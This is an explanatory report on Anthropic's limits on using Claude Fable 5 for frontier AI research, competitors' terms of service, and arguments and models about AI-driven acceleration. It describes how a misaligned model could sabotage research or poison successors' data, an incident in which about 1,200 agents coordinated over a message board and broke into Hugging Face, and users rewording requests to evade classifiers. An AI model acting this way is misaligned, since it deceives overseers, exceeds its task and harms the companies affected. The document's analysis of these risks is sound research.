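# Restricting frontier models from use in AI research: the acceleration concern and the open-science objection

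## What it means to restrict a model's use in AI research

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, can now write the code that trains other language models and run many of the experiments that go into designing them. Someone has to decide who may use each such model to build the next one. The developer's own researchers want to do so, as do many of its paying customers, including direct competitors and academics. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, restricted customers who used Claude Fable 5 for frontier model development. In November 2026 it barred itself from using each new frontier model for capability research for 14 days.

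A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A usage limit is any rule or technical measure that prevents or restricts the use of a model for AI research. This research broadly includes capability research, which aims to make AI systems do more or do the same with less computing power, and safety research, which aims to make them behave as intended or to detect and contain them when they do not. Safety research includes alignment research. A new training method that halves the cost of a model is capability research, and a monitor that catches a model cheating on its tasks is safety research, but many projects are harder to classify.

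### Building a language model, step by step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training. Research means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. Current models help with both, though unevenly.

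The work begins with gathering text and code, much of it from the internet, and filtering out duplicates and junk. A current model can write the filtering code, grade documents for quality and produce synthetic data, which is material that one model writes to train another. Synthetic data has become more important because new data from the internet is running short. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect that after 2028 new internet data will arrive too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress. (The group includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as academics.) Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. It lets a rival copy some of a model's ability without access to its parameters, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its behavior.

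In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text throughout its training data. A training run can take three months or more, so researchers test ideas on small models first and extrapolate to large ones. A current model can write the training code, launch the small runs and look for ways to make training more efficient. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on this kind of work by giving it the same code for training a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the 52-fold result does not imply the same speedup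 on a real training run.

The infrastructure for pretraining consists of thousands of chips, the network between them, and the software that divides the work and recovers when something fails. Much of the work on this infrastructure is repair. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would have needed an estimated two to three days.

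Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a test or a second model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The tasks sit in training environments, such as a copy of a software project with a bug to fix and tests that pass once the bug is gone. Current models can write these environments and the scoring code, and can grade answers that no simple test covers. AI research suits this method well because, as Chan and colleagues point out, an AI agent can change a training process and quickly see whether the change helped. Feedback in biology is much slower and noisier.

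Evaluation means measuring what the finished model can do and how it behaves. In one benchmark, CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Developers also use models as judges. Anthropic, for example, had one Claude model decide whether another had completed its coding sessions successfully. Evaluation serves both capability and safety research, because the same test may show that a training method worked and that the resulting model is dangerous.

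The last step is closest to the hardware. A kernel is a short program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, on a particular chip, and a faster kernel allows more training on the same machines. Writing a kernel resembles Anthropic's speed exercise in that the result can be timed and checked for correctness, so it is the sort of work that current models do well. Models can also help design chips, but a better chip requires years of manufacturing and construction before anyone can train on it, while a software improvement can feed back into the research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on software, and usage limits also matter mostly for software.

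People keep their advantage in choosing among all these possible jobs. Favaro and Clark collected 129 moments from real research sessions at Anthropic when a researcher had taken a detour, and showed models only the work up to that point. A second Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's proposed next step to the researcher's in 64% of cases. That figure by itself overstates how well the models choose, because the test selects for human mistakes. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the second model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

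Safety research draws on the same skills. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how far they could close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

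### From the intelligence explosion to terms of service

Together, these steps form a loop called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build better ones. The loop is full when no human takes part. Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press, writing in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (September 2026), found that some companies use the term whenever AI contributes to improving models, and others only when the process is fully autonomous. The computer scientist John Thickstun told them that under the looser definition it began years ago, because programmers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Fully autonomous self-improvement has not begun, as far as anyone outside the companies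 can tell. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy institute RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It also found no systematic reporting from which to estimate the speed-up, meaning how many times faster research goes with a given model than without it.

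In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could redesign itself and soon leave people far behind, which he called an intelligence explosion. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work would also be better at designing machines. The education company DeepLearning.AI, in *RSI Is the New AGI*, traces the idea from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who treated recursive self-improvement more formally in the 2000s and 2010s. Chan and colleagues use Good's phrase to mean a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their version requires less of the machine at the outset, because a system that could do only AI research could in principle set it off.

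Commercial usage limits started from a different concern, which was competition. In terms of use dated 14 March, OpenAI (2023) forbade customers to use output from its services "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), which had the same date, banned using the services to develop any "machine learning models or related technology", whether or not they competed with Google's. Read literally, that would have prohibited a student from asking Google's chatbot for help building a classifier for a homework assignment.

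The more recent clauses differ in scope. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, bar customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service" without Anthropic's approval. The ban expressly includes training competing AI models, but it also covers products that involve no training, and customers may not help others do anything it prohibits. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) now forbid only developing "models that compete with the Services" and attempting to extract or replicate the underlying models. This restriction is considerably narrower than the 2023 wording.

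In the May 2025 version of its agreement for business customers, OpenAI prohibits using output to develop AI models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services". It defines output as whatever the services return in response to an input, so the clause covers code and debugging advice as well as text that a rival might use for distillation. Customers may still use output to build models that mainly sort or classify data, if they do not distribute or sell them, and to customize OpenAI's models through OpenAI's tools. OpenAI's general terms of use, as of July 2026, repeat the short 2023 clause almost word for word.

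All these clauses restrict use based on competition, which is a poor proxy for danger. A start-up that uses a frontier model to train a weak chatbot for sale breaks them, while a research institute that uses the same model to find a much cheaper training method, and sells nothing, might well comply. The clauses also do not restrict the developer's own staff.

### Three kinds of limit

A developer can enforce a contract only after discovering a breach, by suspending the account or going to arbitration or court. A technical measure can act on each request as it arrives. The usual tool is a classifier, a separate AI system that flags requests in a restricted category. The developer may refuse a flagged request or use a fallback, which hands it to a weaker model than the one the user chose. Neither contracts nor technical measures offer much control over an open-weight model, one whose developer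 has published its parameters. Anyone with the hardware can run and modify such a model without sending requests through the developer's machines.

Restricting a developer's own use of its model requires a different mechanism, because a company will not take legal action against itself and can switch off its own classifiers. One option is a set waiting period after training, during which the developer may not use a new frontier model for capability research. Restricting all developers at once requires a law, or a treaty if several countries take part. Chan and colleagues, for example, want governments to develop options for pausing particular AI research workloads in data centers.

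| Whom the limit binds | What enforces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | Contract, classifier | Anthropic's June 2026 limits on Claude Fable 5 |
| The developer itself | Internal rule | Anthropic's 14-day waiting period |
| Everyone | Law or treaty | Power to pause AI research workloads, a proposal of Chan and colleagues |

An argument for one kind of limit is often an argument against another. If the main danger is that a careless rival catches up with a careful leader, limits on customers look useful, but a waiting period looks harmful because the rival gains ground during it. If the main danger is that a leading company's own research loop runs faster than its staff can supervise, limits on customers miss the most important user and may even widen the leader's advantage. A law that bound every developer would address both worries, but it would give a government power over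 who may do research.

People who hold the acceleration concern think that AI-driven research could advance faster than safety work and public institutions, and that usage limits can give them time to catch up. Anthropic favors having the option of a slowdown and expects that it would take part if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that building self-improving AI is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". The open-science objection is that limits on outsiders take the best research tools away from the people who check the companies' work, while the companies keep using them. The coupling claim is that capability research and safety research can't be separated well enough to restrict only one. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive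 self-improvement safely, but still values the goal because an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. Other skeptics expect usage limits to change little, since a researcher whom one company turns away can go to a competitor or download an open-weight model.

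## The limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two models have the same parameters but different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that keep customers from using its strongest abilities in areas such as hacking and virology. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and went to a small group of vetted partners that defend critical software.

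Anthropic's launch post covered the new classifiers under three headings: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, would answer instead and the user would see a notice. The post touched on competition, since the distillation classifier was aimed at rivals, but it left out a further limit on using Fable 5 for AI research. Only Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a 319-page document of safety and capability tests, disclosed that limit.

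Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, which is in section 1.5 of the card, but the programmer Simon Willison had copied the original onto his blog the day after the release. In the version quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic announced measures to make Claude less effective on "requests targeting frontier LLM development" (LLMs are large language models). Its three examples were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, and the design of machine learning accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic that models need. Few people outside large AI companies and chip makers do any of this work at full scale. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers, especially those most willing to break its terms of service.

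### Weaker answers without notice

In the first version of the limit, Fable 5 answered a flagged request itself, but less well than it could have, and the user received no notice. The card named three methods for lowering the quality of the answers:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads along with the user's request, for example by adding an instruction that the user cannot see.
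- Steering vectors change the model's internal activity. If *h* is the list of numbers that one layer of the model has just computed, the developer adds a multiple of another list *v*, which pushes the output toward or away from some trait. The model then continues from *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the push.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of added or selected parameters and leaves the rest of the model as it was, so a developer can run a weaker variant without storing a second full copy.

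The passage gave these methods only as examples and did not specify which ones Anthropic had chosen or how much worse the answers became. Whatever the method, a detector first had to identify the restricted requests, and users could not see its mistakes. Someone who got a poor answer about training code could not tell whether Anthropic had deliberately degraded it or the model had simply made an error, so they had no reason to report a wrong flag. Anthropic later said that hidden safeguards had very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake), but outsiders could not check this.

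The hidden limit also came up in Anthropic's assessment of the risks from its models. One risk the card considers is that a misaligned Claude model, one with aims its developer did not intend, might undermine research inside other AI companies. In the first edition, a footnote there discussed the alignment of models running under the hidden limit. Anthropic deleted the footnote after replacing the limit. A company that received quietly degraded help with its training code would have had trouble telling whether the cause was Anthropic's safeguard or sabotage by the model.

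Section 7.6 of the card covers the model's welfare under this first version of the limit. Anthropic is uncertain whether language models have any moral status, but it checks each new one for signs of distress. Early prototypes of the limit made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and the affected instances of Mythos 5 showed apparent distress, which Anthropic compared to the "answer thrashing" it had documented in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic then tracked distress during development through outward signs and probes, which measure the internal activity associated with a given concept. It reports that the version it launched caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without the limit.

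Anthropic also worried that the limit might go against the model's preferences, so it gave Claude models internal documents about the planned safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised various concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch, though the section does not list them. In other interviews, about its general situation, Mythos 5 asked for a welfare process around run-time changes to its internals and specifically mentioned those in Fable 5. It preferred the later version of the limit, which passes requests to another model, but still expressed some concerns. This is weak evidence about what, if anything, the model experiences. Anthropic cautions that its probes also respond to the surface meaning of a text, and Mythos 5 repeatedly asked its interviewers not to take its self-reports at face value.

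### The reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release. In the Fortune article *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported that it came from open-source researchers who often disagree with Anthropic, but also from safety experts who usually side with the company and from its former employees. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage".

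Anthropic soon told Fortune that it would make the limit visible, and Goldman reported the change in an article dated 10 June. Anthropic also told WIRED, where Maxwell Zeff reported the story, that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and apologized, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. On 11 June, two days after the disclosure, the company issued a revised system card describing the new version. However, it promised the technical change only "starting this week", with one part due a few days later.

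The trade-off in the apology was between visibility and false positives, as Anthropic explained in a post from its developer account, which Willison also quotes. A visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with few false positives. The reasoning is presumably that people who can see which requests a classifier catches can reword them and try again, so the classifier must also catch the rewordings, and this makes it catch more harmless requests. If Anthropic is right, the visible version should interfere with more harmless work than the hidden one did. A spokesperson told Fortune to expect this, at least for a while, as Anthropic refined the classifiers.

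Anthropic apologized for the concealment and kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals.

### How the visible version works

The revised card describes the limit as a classifier like those for hacking and biology. In Anthropic's apps, the most recent Opus model (Opus 4.8 at release) answers a flagged request, and the app tells the user which model answered. When a program uses Claude through the API, Anthropic's interface for outside software, the default is to block a flagged request and return a reason. Developers can write their own retry with another model or opt in to having Anthropic's servers switch models.

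As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* says that a blocked request returns a normal response marked as a refusal, rather than an error. The response includes a label for the policy area, in this case "frontier_llm". The guide defines this category as requests that could help with the development of competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. It warns, as it already did in mid-June, that benign machine learning work can also trigger the category.

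That definition doesn't quite match the reason given in the card, which is to avoid accelerating AI development as a whole. The guide instead ties the limit to a clause about competition. The difference matters for academics, who sell no rival model but may publish methods that help every frontier developer. The card's examples suggest that the classifier responds to the kind of work regardless of who is doing it, in which case academics could well trigger it.

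The classifier can also react to text that the user didn't type. According to Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and material from connected services. An engineer who asks for a summary of a folder could therefore trigger the limit because of one document in it. After a switch, the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back, which may trigger another switch if the flagged text is still there. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose a weaker model. For API customers who have opted in to automatic fallback, Anthropic's servers similarly send further requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute model for about an hour.

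Anthropic charges for a request as usual even when its classifier for frontier LLM development blocks the request before Fable 5 has written anything. If another model then answers, Anthropic charges for that answer too. It does not charge for requests that the hacking classifier blocks at the same stage. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, since someone who tests thousands of rewordings would have to pay for each.

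Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic, including prompts from rival AI developers, for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train new Claude models on the data. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the company may keep the data for up to two years if it flags a violation, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model because of the retention rule.

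How much a flagged user loses depends on the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The card reports that Fable 5 scored 80% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of problems from real software projects. The gap was wider on the most difficult part of FrontierCode, which judges whether code meets the standards of the project it is meant for. Fable 5 scored 29.3% there and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. The fallback is therefore a modest handicap for routine programming. It is probably a larger one for the long and difficult engineering that the limit is meant to cover, though neither benchmark directly tests the building of frontier models.

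Some users are not subject to the classifier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that Mythos 5 does not include Fable 5's classifiers, so the vetted partners with access to it are bound only by contract. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, including for research.

### How much traffic the limit affects

The original card estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Goldman repeats the 0.03% figure. Noqta (2026), a technology website, puts the share at roughly 0.05% "of tasks", but it seems to have merged several safeguards. It counts distillation attempts among the secretly restricted tasks, although Anthropic handled those separately and openly. It also describes wrong flags on the words "Hello" and "cancer" as silent fallbacks, although the hidden limit involved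 no fallback. Adding distillation might explain the higher number, but this is a guess. The 0.03% figure is better because it comes from the card.

A small share of all traffic can be a large share of one customer's. Suppose all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organizations, and each of them used Fable 5 as much as the average customer. Together they would send 0.1% of the traffic, and the limit would affect 30% of it. If they used the model ten times as much as the average customer, the limit would affect 3% of their traffic. Anthropic's two figures fit either case, so they don't show how much the limit hinders the people it affects.

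The estimate has other weaknesses. The passage did not define traffic, which could mean requests, conversations or the amount of text. Anthropic made the estimate before launch and for the hidden version, which it said could be narrower than a visible one. Section 1.5 of the revised card gives no figure for the replacement and says only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. The launch post's estimate that safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions is no substitute, because it covers the visible safeguards in place on the first day and counts sessions.

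Anthropic has given no number for false positives in this category either. Its developer guide justifies charging for blocked requests by saying that biology, frontier LLM development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning have low volumes of false positives, as of September 2026. The help article says that false positive rates are lowest in these categories. Both statements could be true of a classifier that is wrong about half the requests it flags. Out of a million requests, a limit that flags 0.03% catches 300. If 150 of those were harmless, the volume of false positives would be low, and so would the rate, at about 0.015% of all harmless requests. The share of flagged requests that were harmless would be a more useful figure, especially for people who do safety research with the same tools as frontier developers.

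### Later models and other developers

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time after the launch and later restored it. The limit on AI research was still in force on 16 October 2026, when the help article applied it to both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and described it as covering a "narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks". The article still listed distributed training infrastructure and accelerator design as examples, but it had dropped pretraining pipelines and added kernels for certain non-standard chips. Both lists are only examples, so the change doesn't show that Anthropic had stopped restricting help with pretraining pipelines. The article named the Opus models that take over flagged requests about biology and hacking, but none for requests about frontier LLM development.

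System cards are no longer a reliable source on the limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, mentions biology and cybersecurity when it introduces the model's extra safeguards. Its introduction has no equivalent of the June section that disclosed the limit on AI research, although the help article shows that Fable 5.1 has such a limit. The safeguards section of Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* names only cybersecurity and biology. This is little evidence that Anthropic has dropped the limit, because the launch post for Fable 5 also omitted it on a day when it was in force.

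It is unclear whether the other current models also restrict AI research. The developer guide of 24 November lists Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, alongside Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, among the models whose classifiers can decline a request. It also lists the "frontier_llm" category, but not which models use it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 hands flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and does so less often than Fable 5, but this does not show whether Opus 5 restricts AI research. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability. If it follows that principle here, weaker models should have looser limits or none, and a customer who wants help with a training cluster would do better to start with one of them.

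It is also unknown whether other companies have a limit of this kind. OpenAI and Google contractually forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models, but those terms don't show whether either company also detects such requests as they arrive and blocks them or weakens the answers. After the Fable 5 episode, the absence of a notice is not good evidence that a company has no such limit.

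## The acceleration concern

Three arguments support usage limits. Faster AI research may leave too little time for testing and safety research, and for public institutions to adapt (the time argument). A developer that sells a strong model may speed up other developers with weaker safeguards (the spillover argument). A misaligned model used at another company could corrupt that company's research (the sabotage argument). Anthropic's documents contain all three arguments, but the arguments justify different limits.

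### The time argument

Safety researchers learn most from models that resemble the dangerous systems they are worried about. A footnote in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives three ways in which acceleration could increase risk. Acceleration shortens the period when models are capable enough to be worth studying but too weak to do great harm, gives developers fewer chances to test and improve safeguards, and leaves the rest of the world less time to understand, adapt to and regulate AI. Tom Davidson of the research nonprofit Forethought made a similar point in Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*, arguing that caution matters most when the most extreme risks emerge, which makes it a bad time for progress to speed up.

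Some defenses can speed up along with the threats. Chan and colleagues give cybersecurity as an example, because AI may help defenders about as quickly as it helps attackers. Defense is harder in biology. AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

Acceleration could also weaken oversight. As AI systems take over more of the research, people have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. Chan and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone on a cybersecurity test, coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents weren't doing AI research, so the incident shows only that a developer can lose track of a large group of agents.

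A third worry is that a state with a modest lead in military technology might turn it into a decisive one within months, and that rivals who saw this coming might attack first.

Anthropic's footnote also lists three ways faster progress could reduce risk. It could preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. It could lead people to build very advanced AI with something like today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. It could also lead them to build it before computing hardware becomes extremely plentiful, since plentiful hardware might allow an even more abrupt acceleration. The hardware point is a problem for proposals to pause software research for a long time while chip factories keep running. Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether acceleration raises or lowers risk overall.

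The time argument applies to whoever does the fastest frontier research, mostly the leading developers. It therefore supports limits on a developer's use of its own models. The case for a law that binds every developer is even stronger, because a company that slows down alone gains the world little time if a rival is close behind. Limits on customers help only if those customers are also doing frontier research.

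### The spillover argument

Even if Anthropic kept the direct risks from its own models low, those models could help other developers build systems that "pose similar risks" without comparable safeguards. Section 6.1 of the Risk Report describes several ways this could happen. Rivals may distill Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms, obtain leaked trade secrets, or study Claude and infer how Anthropic improved it. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry, and its orders for computing capacity encourage suppliers to build more.

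In the revised system card for Fable 5, Anthropic cites this section as the motive for limiting the model's use in AI research. The June limit restricts the help a rival's engineers can get from Claude with training infrastructure or chip design, but the February list doesn't mention such help. Adding it is reasonable, though the Risk Report doesn't estimate how much it speeds a rival up, and Anthropic acknowledges in the card that it remains uncertain how severe the risk is. The classifier for frontier LLM development also doesn't address most of the February list. It does nothing about leaks or imitation, a separate classifier handles distillation, and a successful Fable 5 presumably draws more money into AI regardless of what its safeguards block.

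The argument assumes that the developer imposing the limit is more careful than the developers it slows down. Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing this about itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined a different part of the Risk Report, the section that rates the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that rating. This is a reason not to take a developer's assessment of its own safeguards on trust, though it doesn't mean that the risk was high or that any rival was more careful.

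Spillover justifies limits on outsiders, particularly those with poor safeguards, but not a waiting period, because a careless rival could catch up in that time. Anthropic makes a related argument in the next part of the Risk Report, saying that staying at the frontier lets it develop safety practices that others can copy and gives it credibility with policymakers. A law requiring the same safeguards from every developer could also address spillover.

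### The sabotage argument

The Risk Report describes several ways a misaligned Claude model could do damage inside Anthropic. It could deliberately do poor work on safety research, leave hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or poison the data that trains its successors. Anthropic says in section 2.4.3.1 of the Fable 5 card that many similar risks arise when another company with the resources to train frontier models gives Claude an important role in its research.

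The card lists three mitigating factors. Anthropic considers Claude unlikely to have consistent goals that would lead it to undermine research, and rates this as a moderate factor. A second moderate factor is that few frontier developers should be using Fable 5 for such work, since its terms forbid it and the new safeguards make the model less attractive for it. Monitoring is a weak factor, because Anthropic sees much less of what happens at other companies than at its own. It does expect those companies to have a fair chance of noticing sabotage themselves, from the model's visible reasoning or clumsy actions. Anthropic rates the overall risk from misaligned actions by its models as very low.

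Some of the test results are less reassuring than that rating. In outside tests, Mythos 5 was more likely than earlier models to continue a task whose first steps already aimed to compromise research. Anthropic gives this little weight because the testers had written those steps. In a few quick tests, its models also tended to take a more positive view of Anthropic than of other frontier developers, but this did not lead them to undermine anyone's work.

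It is unclear how much the limit on Fable 5 reduces this risk. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic rates as about as well aligned as Mythos 5, so the switch helps mainly because a weaker model should be worse at subtle sabotage. Customers might instead turn to another company's model. That could increase the risk, because Anthropic's tests found that Claude behaves better than other developers' models.

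The sabotage argument supports limits on outsiders, since Anthropic can't watch them closely, but it applies equally to Anthropic. The Risk Report describes serious sabotage as very unlikely while people closely review an unreliable model's work, but as highly plausible if models with dangerous goals routinely do important technical work with little oversight. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. A waiting period fits the sabotage argument well because it gives the developer time to test a new model before using it to help build the next one.

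### A model of the feedback loop

How urgent the time argument is depends on whether automated research would keep getting faster or gradually run out of improvements to find. Economists study this with a simple model. Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research work a fixed set of chips can do. Let *R* be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The model assumes that

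*S* = *R*^*r*

where *r* describes how well further effort pays off. Once AI systems do all the research, better software also provides a larger workforce, so effort accumulates in proportion to *S*:

d*R*/d*t* = *kS*

where *k* is a constant. To double *S*, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), and so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But the workforce is now twice as large. The time for each doubling, compared with the previous one, is therefore

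2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much effort as the last, but a workforce that has also doubled finishes it in 0.89 times as long. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much effort and 1.19 times as long. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after full automation took that long, the tenth would take about 1.6 months with an *r* of 1.2 and about 21 months with an *r* of 0.8.

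| *r* | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 21 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 7 weeks |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1 week |

When *r* is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. At *r* = 1.2, the software would become infinitely good after about 41 months. That can't happen, so *r* must eventually fall below 1 as research approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

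The model makes several strong assumptions. It assumes that AI systems do all the research, including the parts that people still do better, and that each doubling of *S* doubles the effective number of researchers. The second assumption is natural if the software needs less computing power to run, because the same chips can then run twice as many copies, but much less clear if the software becomes more capable. The model also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, without duplicating each other's work or waiting for earlier results. Finally, it assumes that chips and data don't hold the work back, that *r* stays the same, and that a new AI system can start work without a training run of several months.

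A value of *r* below 1 would not by itself refute the time argument, because the formula only compares each doubling with the previous one, not how long the first one takes. If full automation suddenly provided far more researchers than a company employs today, the first few doublings could be very fast, even if each later one took longer than the last.

### Estimates of *r*

The most relevant estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on AI progress in three subfields. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Each has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. Only one excludes values below 1, so the data favor acceleration but are compatible with a loop that fades.

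There are also reasons to doubt the data. Researchers' computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to better ideas may have come from more chips. That would make the estimates of *r* too high for a period in which computing power grows slowly. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which could make their estimate too high or too low.

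Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general version of the model, with a separate parameter, λ, for how much faster improvements arrive when more researchers work at the same time. The simple model sets λ to 1. Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and *r* of about 1.39. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

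That value of λ is surprisingly high, because it means that twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, although the paper itself points out that additional researchers may duplicate each other's efforts. With λ set to 1 and *r* left at 1.39, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would arrive in just under two years. With *r* at 1.2, the low end of the central estimates, it would take about three years. Progress would accelerate in each case, but three years would give institutions considerably longer to respond.

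### Computing power as the bottleneck

The main objection to the model is that AI research requires experiments as well as researchers. Without more chips, a million automated researchers would have to share the existing ones. One estimate suggests that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments.

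Whether limited computing power prevents an acceleration depends on how well labor can substitute for it. Better researchers might choose more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale, or work out the answer without an experiment. The feedback loop continues if they can do enough of this, but if every improvement requires a fixed amount of experimentation, the extra researchers will have to wait for chips.

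In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labor can substitute for computing power, using changes in their relative prices. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and frontier runs by the same factor, and experiments would still have to keep pace with the largest models. If experiments can stay small, the objection is much weaker.

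Evidence supports both possibilities. Some improvements show their full value only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones, so a small experiment could have led researchers to underrate it. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and they may get better at it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings on substitution inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the paper, so this is partly a judgment on their own work.

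Forecasts vary widely as a result. Transformer cites research based on interviews with AI researchers, which estimated that progress could speed up by a factor of 2 to 20. Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, thought capabilities could increase a thousandfold within one year. An increase that large would be unlikely if computing power tightly limited progress.

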